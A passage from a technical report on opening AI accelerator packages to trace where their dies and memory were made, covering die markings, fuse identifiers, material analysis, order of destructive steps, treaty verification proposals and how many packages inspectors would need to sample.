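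A forger can sand off the printing and engrave new text, or move a genuine lid to another package. Marks in the substrate's copper are harder to change but may identify only the company that made the substrate.

### Marks in the die's metal

Designers often draw a company logo, a part number, a year or a revision letter into a die's metal layers. An inspector reads these marks with a microscope after freeing the die or removing its layers from the back.

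The marks on a die are good evidence of its design and revision but weaker evidence of which fab made it, because they come from the design files, and two fabs using the same files could produce the same marks. A year marked on the die usually refers to the design, so the die may have been made several years later.

Changing a metal mark after manufacture would mean cutting into the die, which should leave visible damage. But a company that makes its own copy of the die can include or omit any mark it likes.

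Ordinary metal marks are the same on every die of a design. Digitho has developed a way to print a different dot code on each die, using a second exposure with a reprogrammable mask. Its chief executive told Semiconductor Engineering that infrared or X-ray equipment can read the code in a finished product unless an opaque layer blocks it, and that an analyst can still recover a blocked code by removing the layers. Accelerators now in use are unlikely to carry such a code.

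### Traces at the die's edges

The saw cuts a wafer along narrow lanes between the dies. Foundries put alignment marks and small test circuits in these lanes, and cutting often leaves fragments of them along the die's edge. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* gives the die's size as 10.50 × 10.23 mm inside its seal, the protective ring around the circuits, and 10.66 × 10.39 mm in full. The leftover strip therefore averages 80 µm wide on each side.

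The strip could help identify the foundry because the foundry, not the customer, usually designs its contents. An inspector could use an optical or electron microscope to compare the fragments in the strip with those on dies of known origin. It is unknown how reliably the fragments identify a foundry, and a manufacturer that wanted to hide a die's origin could cut closer to the seal or leave the lanes empty.

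The sides of the die also show how the wafer was cut. A saw leaves grooves and chipped edges, while a laser leaves melted material. Many companies use the same kinds of equipment, so these marks are more useful for showing that two dies came through different assembly lines than for identifying either line. Polishing the edge removes these marks.

### Identifiers stored in fuses

Many chips store an identifier in fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer permanently changes with an electric current during testing. This can be the most specific evidence in the package. U-Boot, an open-source program that starts up computers, includes code for reading the identifier in several of Nvidia's Tegra processors, which are much smaller than its data-center chips. The 64-bit number contains:

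- a chip code and a vendor code, with 4 bits each
- a fab code, with 6 bits
- a lot code, with 26 bits
- a wafer number, with 6 bits
- the die's horizontal and vertical position on the wafer, with 9 bits each

Other companies store similar information. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that records the lot, wafer and position. The company programs this number when it first tests the device. Microchip's *Signature* describes a serial number made up of the same three items. Users can read the serial number but not write or erase it.

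An inspector usually needs the manufacturer's records to turn a lot number into a date or a customer's name, but comparing identifiers can help even without those records. Two dies from the same wafer probably left the factory together, which would be useful to know about a package with two processor dies, such as the Ascend 910C. If two dies have identifiers with the same lot, wafer and position, at least one identifier is false.

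Each HBM stack has its own identifier. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), an early version of the industry standard, requires each stack to return an 82-bit code on request. The code includes the manufacturer (Samsung, SK hynix or Micron), a location code, the year and week of manufacture and a 34-bit serial number. The location code has only 16 possible values, and each manufacturer decides what they mean. An inspector would also have to find out whether the date refers to the wafers or to the finished stack.

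If the HBM2E memory in the Ascend 910C follows this format, its stored dates could help show whether Samsung and SK hynix made the stacks before the 2020 restrictions. The later HBM3 and HBM4 standards may arrange the fields differently.

Reading these numbers normally requires a working device. The processor has to request the HBM code through a test port on the stack. For Nvidia's own identifiers, the company's *System ECID Information* describes how software on DRIVE car computers reads a 512-bit record. One of the two methods works only while the system is starting up or shutting down, and a configuration setting has to allow access. The names of the setting and of a software function suggest that the system returns a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the original. An inspector could use a hash to check whether two readings match, but could not get the lot number from it.

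A stored identifier can be false. Microwave Journal's *Supply chain security and counterfeit detection using universal chip telemetry (UCT)* warns that counterfeiters can obtain unprogrammed devices and program them with a genuine device's identifier. Altering an identifier already programmed into fuses is harder because a blown fuse cannot be restored. If a blown fuse counts as 1, a forger could change 0101 to 0111 but not to 0001.

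Falsifying the reading may be easier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying limits on AI training, notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat the mechanisms that ensure its software reports accurately, so an inspector should use independent equipment where possible.

If the device no longer runs, a microscope may still reveal the fuses. *Die Identification by Optically Reading Selectively Blowable Fuse Elements* (Fucili, Mirabelli and Papillo, 2019) proposes fuses that remain visible to optical inspection. On an ordinary accelerator die, an analyst would have to uncover the fuses and then learn the order of the bits. Programming also changes some types of fuse too little for an optical microscope to show.

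### Dimensions and materials

An analyst measures transistors and wiring on a thin cross-section in an electron microscope and identifies the metals with X-ray spectroscopy. These measurements are the strongest physical evidence of the maker, because a forger cannot change the transistors after the die is finished.

An analyst needs several measurements to compare manufacturing processes. Intel's 18A process supports a spacing of 32 nm between its finest metal lines, but its Panther Lake processor uses 36 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. The SMIC-made Kirin 9030 uses 32.5 nm, so by this spacing alone it would look closer to the published limit of Intel's process than Intel's own product does. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel* lists other dimensions needed for a fair comparison, including the spacing of the gates (which switch the transistors)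 and of the fins (the silicon ridges that carry the current).

TechInsights used this approach on the Kirin 9000S. The chip's features were larger than those TechInsights had seen on 5 nm chips, but the process was more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm one. The team then measured the gates, fins and lower wiring, and concluded from "various identifying features on the die" that SMIC was the maker. Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process* reports that TechInsights found the same minimum features, wiring layers and critical dimensions in the later Kirin 9020 as in the 9000S. The match identifies the process but doesn't show which building SMIC ran it in.

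JEDEC lets each manufacturer choose the shape and metal of the through-silicon vias (TSVs) in its memory stacks. The vias can be cylinders, cones or rings, made of copper or tungsten. A cross-section shows both features, but two companies could make the same choice.

### Underfill, solder and filler

The polymers and solder are mainly evidence of who assembled the package or stack. Infrared spectroscopy shows the type of resin, an electron microscope shows the size and shape of the filler particles, and X-ray spectroscopy shows the metals in the solder. If the underfill beneath one memory stack differs from that beneath its neighbors, somebody may have replaced the stack.

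These materials are not very specific to one packaging company, because their suppliers also sell to its competitors. Anyone imitating a package can try to buy the same materials. The recipe can also change during a product's life.

Inside a memory stack, a 7 µm gap under a 10.5 × 9.5 mm die holds at most 0.7 mm³ of polymer. Wax or epoxy from the laboratory can easily contaminate a sample that small, so the operator should also keep some of every material used to mount or protect the specimen.

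### Telling fabs and production runs apart

The published tests described here use electrical measurements. Helinski, Cole and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories designed a chip with 512 small test circuits and had two fabs make it with a 350 nm process (*Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*). They measured 79 working chips from one fab and 80 from the other, which came in two production lots of 40. Software trained on the measurements assigned 157 of the 159 chips (98.7%) to the correct fab.

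The same method also separated the two lots from the second fab, with one error in 80 chips. This makes the first result harder to interpret, because the first fab supplied only one lot and the software may have learned the difference between lots rather than between fabs. Chips from every lot also appeared in both the training and test groups, so the software was never tested on a new lot. Helinski and colleagues warn that, with only three lots, the results may be due to chance. A stronger test would use many lots from each fab and keep some of them out of the training.

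The experiment shows why several measurements work better than one. Applying a simple cutoff to the resistance of any one metal layer identified the wrong fab 41–46% of the time, little better than guessing. The best single measurement, taken on a type of capacitor, was wrong about 4% of the time.

*A machine learning approach to fab-of-origin attestation* (2016) is closer to an inspector's problem because it used a commercial product, a 65 nm radio chip that Texas Instruments made in two fabs. The method checks whether a chip matches those from an approved fab. It relies on how that fab's peculiarities affect one particular design, so an inspector would need reference measurements for each accelerator design.

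*Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) describes a related method for identifying the origin of DRAM. The method stores only a few statistics for a large group of chips, so nobody has to register each chip in advance. That work used ordinary memory, so an inspector would have to test the method again on HBM.

None of the studies cited here shows that wire dimensions, TSV shape, bump composition, underfill chemistry or edge traces can distinguish between two fabs running the same process, or between two production runs at one fab. Foundries try to make their fabs produce the same result, so an inspector should not name a fab from these features alone. The electrical evidence comes from much older processes than those used in current accelerators.

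### What each step destroys

The table lists each step's effect on the evidence still present when that step began. It applies when the operator keeps the lid, frees the dies by removing the substrate and interposer from below, thins each die from the back without reaching the transistors, and then makes one vertical cut.

| Evidence | Lid removal | Mold removal | Die separation | Thinning | Sectioning |
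|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid marks | Partly lost: milling can cut the printing | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Substrate marks | Intact | Partly lost: acid and plasma attack the coating | Lost: the mill removes the substrate | Intact | Partly lost: the cut removes a strip |
| Marks in the die's metal | Intact | Intact | Partly lost: polishing off bumps can wear the top layer | Intact | Partly lost: the cut removes a strip |
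| Die edges | Intact | Partly lost: lasers and fluorine can erase traces | Partly lost: tools can chip the edges | Partly lost: grinding shortens the sides | Partly lost: the cut crosses two edges |
| Stored identifiers, read electrically | Intact unless a die cracks | Partly lost: acid can break connections | Lost: the die has no power or signal path | Partly lost: a crack can disable the die | Lost: the cut breaks the circuits |
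| Transistors and wiring | Intact | Intact | Partly lost: polishing can wear the top layer | Intact | Partly lost: the cut removes a strip |
| TSVs | Intact | Intact | Partly lost: those in the interposer go with it | Partly lost: grinding can shorten them | Partly lost: the cut removes a strip |
| Bumps and solder | Partly lost: heat thickens the intermetallics | Partly lost: acid corrodes exposed solder | Lost: the operator removes the joints | Intact | Partly lost: the cut removes a strip |
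| Underfill | Intact | Partly lost: plasma and acid remove exposed edges | Lost: the operator removes it to free the die | Intact | Partly lost: the cut removes a strip |
| Molding compound and filler | Intact | Lost: the epoxy breaks down and the filler washes away | Intact if left in place | Partly lost: grinding also removes compound beside the die | Partly lost: the cut removes a strip |

Die separation does the most damage, with four kinds of evidence lost. An inspector should record as much as possible before it begins.

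### The order of work

The table leads to the following order:

1. **Photograph** the package from every side, with a scale, while it is still on its board. Record all printing and dot codes.
2. **Image** the inside with a quick, low-dose X-ray.
3. **Read the electronic identifiers** while the device still runs, and make any electrical measurements.
4. **Finish the imaging** with long X-ray scans and acoustic microscopy. The long scans wait until now because of their radiation dose.
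5. **Open** the package by removing the lid. Keep the lid, scrape off some of the thermal material and photograph the backs of the dies.
6. **Sample the polymers** before using acid or plasma. Take molding compound from several places and underfill from the edges of the dies.
7. **Separate** the dies. Collect solder and more underfill as they become accessible, and photograph all four edges of each die before grinding it.
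8. **Thin and section** the dies, starting with any that have a duplicate in the package.

If the accelerator is still in a working server, the operator should read its identifiers there before disconnecting anything. Moving the accelerator to another machine could cause a fault or require software that the inspector does not have.

The sixth step may change how the operator removes the molding compound. A laser, for example, can char the epoxy that the inspector wants to analyze, so samples have to come from areas the beam has not touched.

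### Custody records and reference samples

Custody begins with proof that the inspector has the right package. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that an inspector first check that a chip's serial number matches the one requested, to confirm that the owner has brought the randomly selected chip and has not secretly sold it. A matching number is weaker proof if the owner could have copied it, so the inspector should also photograph and seal the package when selecting it.

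Opening the package turns one item into dozens. Onto Innovation, which sells equipment and software to chipmakers, explains that a manufacturer can lose track of a chip each time its physical form changes, such as from wafer to package, unless someone records both the old and new labels. A laboratory can lose track of parts in the same way when it takes a package apart, especially DRAM dies that look alike.

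Each fragment should have a label that shows which part it came from, such as "package 3, stack 2, die 5". The record should also show which way the die faced, who handled it, when, and with what tool and settings. The operator can hash each image file as soon as the microscope saves it, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed.

The inspector should keep the lid, offcuts, polymer samples and removed dies, even if they seem to have no further use. Where possible, the inspector should also leave one memory stack unopened so that another laboratory can repeat the work. If the owner and the inspector may disagree about the result, each can keep a sealed share of the fragments.

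Manufacturers' records can fill in the earlier history. SEMI, an industry association, publishes standards for identifying a device from manufacture through testing and assembly to the final system. An inspector would need to get such records from the companies, and could then compare them with the lot and serial numbers in the package.

Nearly every physical comparison also requires reference samples. Identifying a maker requires parts of known origin from each plausible company. Identifying a fab or a production run requires samples from many lots from each fab, made with the same process and preferably to the same design. The operator should put some of these parts through the same opening steps as the unknown package, because heat and chemicals can create differences that were not there when the parts left the factory.

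## Practitioner surveys, treaty proposals and the number of packages an inspection needs

The previous section gives the order of work for one package. An inspectorate would have many, so it would also need to know how often the work fails and how many packages to open. Failure analysts have described which parts of the work they find hard. Researchers planning international AI agreements have described what inspectors should check on a chip, but have said little about how to get inside one.

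### A survey of failure analysts

*Failure Analysis in Transition*, published by University of Florida researchers in June 2026, reports a survey with about 100 anonymous responses. Of the respondents, 22% worked for packaging and assembly companies, 19% for chip designers without factories, 16% for failure analysis laboratories, and 10% each for system makers and tool vendors. The remaining 23% included university researchers and material suppliers. Most respondents (69%) worked on chiplets, 3D stacks or similar products, but only 16% worked on memory.

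| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which new architecture is hardest to analyze? | Hybrid bonding 54%; gate-all-around transistors 24%; power wiring on the back of the die 14%; other 8% |
| Which methods most need improvement? | Non-destructive 72%; destructive 28% |
| How important is each area in the coming years? (out of 10) | Packages 7.92; whole systems 7.56; locating faults in a device 7.51; physical analysis of a device 7.03 |
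| What would speed up the work most? (out of 10) | Sharper non-destructive imaging 8.18; AI that detects defects 7.27; combining data from different tools 6.85; automated sample preparation 6.56 |
| Does the industry need formal data standards? | Yes 83%; no 17% |

The survey may overstate how difficult hybrid bonding would be for an inspector. Respondents most often mentioned difficulty finding voids, gaps and misalignment at the bond, which matters much less to someone photographing a layout than to someone looking for a defect. Their other two complaints, damage from cutting cross-sections and warped dies, would affect both.

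Automated sample preparation may also be more useful to an inspectorate than its low score suggests. An inspectorate might open dozens of packages of the same type, whereas a failure analyst often has one faulty part and one chance to find the defect.

These figures are opinions from people who chose to answer, and people who struggle with advanced packages, or who sell tools for them, may have been more likely to do so. The published results give neither the exact number of responses nor the response rate. Even in a random sample of 100, the 54% for hybrid bonding would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 16% who worked on memory amount to only about 16 people.

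### Discussions at ISTFA 2025

More than 80 people attended a session on sample preparation at the 2025 International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis (ISTFA), according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis. Susan Li of Marvell said large devices were difficult to prepare and stress from polishing made faults harder to locate. An inspector could tolerate this stress unless it cracked a die or bent the surface so much that a cut crossed several layers.

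The group thought AI would be most practical for recognizing layers in high-volume manufacturing and less practical for unusual, one-off jobs. Opening many packages of one type would fall between the two.

At another session, on packages that combine several components, Chandu Tanukonda of Intel said analysts needed test and assembly data for every component, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis. An outside inspector would often lack this data. Neither session's summary includes failure rates.

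### What treaty proposals ask inspectors to check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements treat a chip as something to count and track. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes visits to chip factories among ten ways to detect violations. Inspectors could look at a sample of chips, "potentially midway through production", to check for agreed security features. The paper gives no sample size or method of examination. A die sampled before packaging would be easier to examine because it has no molding compound, underfill or neighboring chips, but the inspection would not show which memory was later packaged with it.

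*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors review chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. Checking a finished chip against its design would normally mean looking at its circuits, but the paper does not say whether inspectors would open packages to do so. It also proposes that companies document every transfer of components along the supply chain, and warns that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary.

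*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies on a similar chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, the last holder on record is responsible. Inspectors would audit the register at random, visiting sites from factories to data centers. According to the proposal, they would not need to check every chip, because anyone training a frontier model in secret would have to divert a large number.

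The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers the production of memory and logic dies as well as testing, packaging and assembly. It acknowledges that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside, but leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. Another article of the treaty forbids countries from destroying AI chips without oversight and requires a certificate for each destruction. Inspectors who open packages under such a treaty would need a similar procedure for their own samples.

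*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six of the eight include tracking chip production and three include factory inspections, but no category covers opening packages. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore follow each new accelerator from fabrication through packaging to a monitored data center.

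This is a good argument for keeping records at the packaging plant, but records can be false. TSMC knew which customer ordered the dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The mismatch between that customer and the dies' end user became public only after TechInsights opened a finished product.

Two proposals from 2023 describe inspections in more detail, and neither involves taking a package apart. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the chip's activity logs and looks for physical tampering. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts methods from nuclear inspections, including random selection by serial number and video surveillance.

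The proposals that come closest to looking inside a chip are about security hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor", a chip that would sit beside an accelerator and check that it follows agreed rules. Testers would examine a small random sample of these processors and thoroughly image only some of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers having security features built into AI chips log the chips' activity, but lists untrusted suppliers among this approach's severe security problems.

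| Proposal | What inspectors would examine | Does this involve opening packages? |
|---|---|---|
| *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* | Serial numbers, logs and signs of tampering | No |
| Baker | Serial numbers and signs of tampering | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | A sample of chips, possibly during production | Not stated |
| Scher and Thiergart | A few finished chips, compared with their design | Not stated |
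| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Custody records and sites | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues | Production from memory and logic dies to assembly | Left to an annex |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | The movement of every new chip | Not stated |
| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | Images of some sampled guarantee processors | Probably, but no procedure given |
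| *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | Scans of randomly selected chips | Probably, but no procedure given |

A guarantee processor would be harder to sample once in use, because its designers want a secure enclosure around it. In one version that Scher and Thiergart describe, breaking the enclosure destroys the chip. Inspectors would do better to take samples before the manufacturer fits the enclosure.

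### How many packages to open

Suppose a country has declared who made the dies in all its accelerators, but 5% of the packages contain dies from another source. An inspector who picks one package at random has a 95% chance of missing them. With *n* packages, the chance of missing them every time is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 59 packages, so an inspector who picks 59 has at least a 95% chance of including one or more with undeclared dies.

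The inspector also has to recognize an undeclared package after opening it. If the examination succeeds 80% of the time, each randomly chosen package has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% chance of exposing the violation. The general formula is:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *u* × *r*), rounded up

Here *c* is the chance of detection the inspector wants, *u* is the share of undeclared packages and *r* is the chance of recognizing one. With *c* = 0.95, *u* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.80, the inspection needs 74 packages.

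| Share of undeclared packages | Packages needed if recognition never fails | Packages needed if recognition succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 18 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

Failures in the laboratory also lower *r*. If the inspector can recognize a package only by its memory's base die, and reaches that die 54% of the time, as in the earlier twelve-die example, the number of packages needed for a 5% share rises to 110.

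The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **The list is complete.** The inspector chooses at random from every package in the stock, and the owner cannot swap a package after the choice. Accelerators missing from the list have no chance of selection, however many packages the inspector opens.
- **The stock is large.** In a small stock, each package opened removes a noticeable share of the rest. With 10 undeclared packages among 200, 51 would be enough instead of 59.
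- **Misses are independent.** If the laboratory has no reference sample from the true maker, it may miss every undeclared package, and opening more would not help.
- **There are no false alarms.** The laboratory never mistakes a declared package for an undeclared one.

A clean result does not show that every package is as declared. If the inspector opens 59 packages and finds nothing, it is unlikely that 5% or more of the stock differs from its declaration, but 5% of a million accelerators is 50,000. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In a stock of a million, 10,000 is 1%, so the inspector would need to open 299 packages to find a violation of that size, even if they recognized every altered package they opened.

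The treaty proposals can use much larger samples because their inspections are quick. Baker uses an equivalent formula, but without the allowance for missed recognition. For a hypothetical stock of 2.5 billion chips, Baker calculates that inspectors would need to examine 58,000–580,000 a year for a 90% chance of detecting a violation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day.

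Opening packages is far slower. By the earlier estimate, plasma would take about 40 hours to remove molding compound to the depth of a memory stack, so one machine running continuously would need about four months to process 74 packages.

An inspector could save time by X-raying a large sample and opening only part of it, much as the guarantee-processor proposal limits thorough imaging to a subset. But for any feature that can't be seen without opening the package, only the opened packages count toward the sample size.

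### When two packages count as a pair

An inspector cannot always get all the evidence from one package, because some cuts rule out others. For example, seeing both a cross-section of the metal films under the lid and the processor's full circuit layout takes two matching packages.

The inspector would choose 74 packages at random and then find a partner for each, for a total of 148. The 80% is now the chance that the two examinations together identify the source. The partners do not count as extra random choices, because the inspector selects them for their similarity.

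The match matters because both packages in a pair have to come from the same undeclared source. If the inspector chose the partners at random too, both packages would be undeclared in only 0.25% of pairs (0.05 × 0.05), and the inspection would need 1,497 pairs. If the partner of an undeclared package is also undeclared 90% of the time, 82 pairs are enough.

Packages with the same product name can contain different parts. Samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, contained memory from two different companies. To count as a pair, two packages should also have the same revision and date code, the same lot numbers where the inspector can read them, and the same joint layout and stack heights in X-ray images. After removing the lids, the inspector can also compare the backs of the dies.

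Two packages being compared have to match in the part under study. If their processor dies come from the same lot, they are a good pair for studying the processor, but the shared lot is little evidence that the memory beside those dies also matches.

Duplicate parts inside one package can sometimes replace a second package. A GH100 has six memory positions, so an inspector can section one stack and grind down another if their stored identifiers and X-ray images match. The GH100 has only one processor die, so tests that destroy different parts of that die still require two packages.

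### Wrong answers

The 80% in these examples is hypothetical. The survey covered what analysts found difficult, and the treaty proposals assume that inspectors can tell a compliant chip from a non-compliant one. Neither the survey nor the proposals measure how often an examination correctly identifies a die's origin.

If a laboratory recognized all 14 undeclared packages in a blind test like the one suggested earlier for TechInsights, that would be good evidence that it can recognize at least 80% of such packages. A laboratory with a lower rate would recognize all 14 less than 5% of the time.

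False alarms are harder to rule out. If a laboratory wrongly flags 1% of honest packages, testing 74 packages from a completely honest stock will produce at least one false alarm slightly more than half the time. To keep that risk below 5%, the laboratory must correctly clear about 99.93% of honest packages. Demonstrating that accuracy with the same confidence would require testing more than 4,300 honest packages without a mistake, which is impractical if each one has to be opened.

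It would be more practical to have a second laboratory examine every package the first one flags. If each laboratory wrongly flags 1% of honest packages and their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly flag the same package in a sample of 74 is less than 1%. The second laboratory would need its own reference samples, because a mislabeled shared reference could lead both to the same wrong answer.
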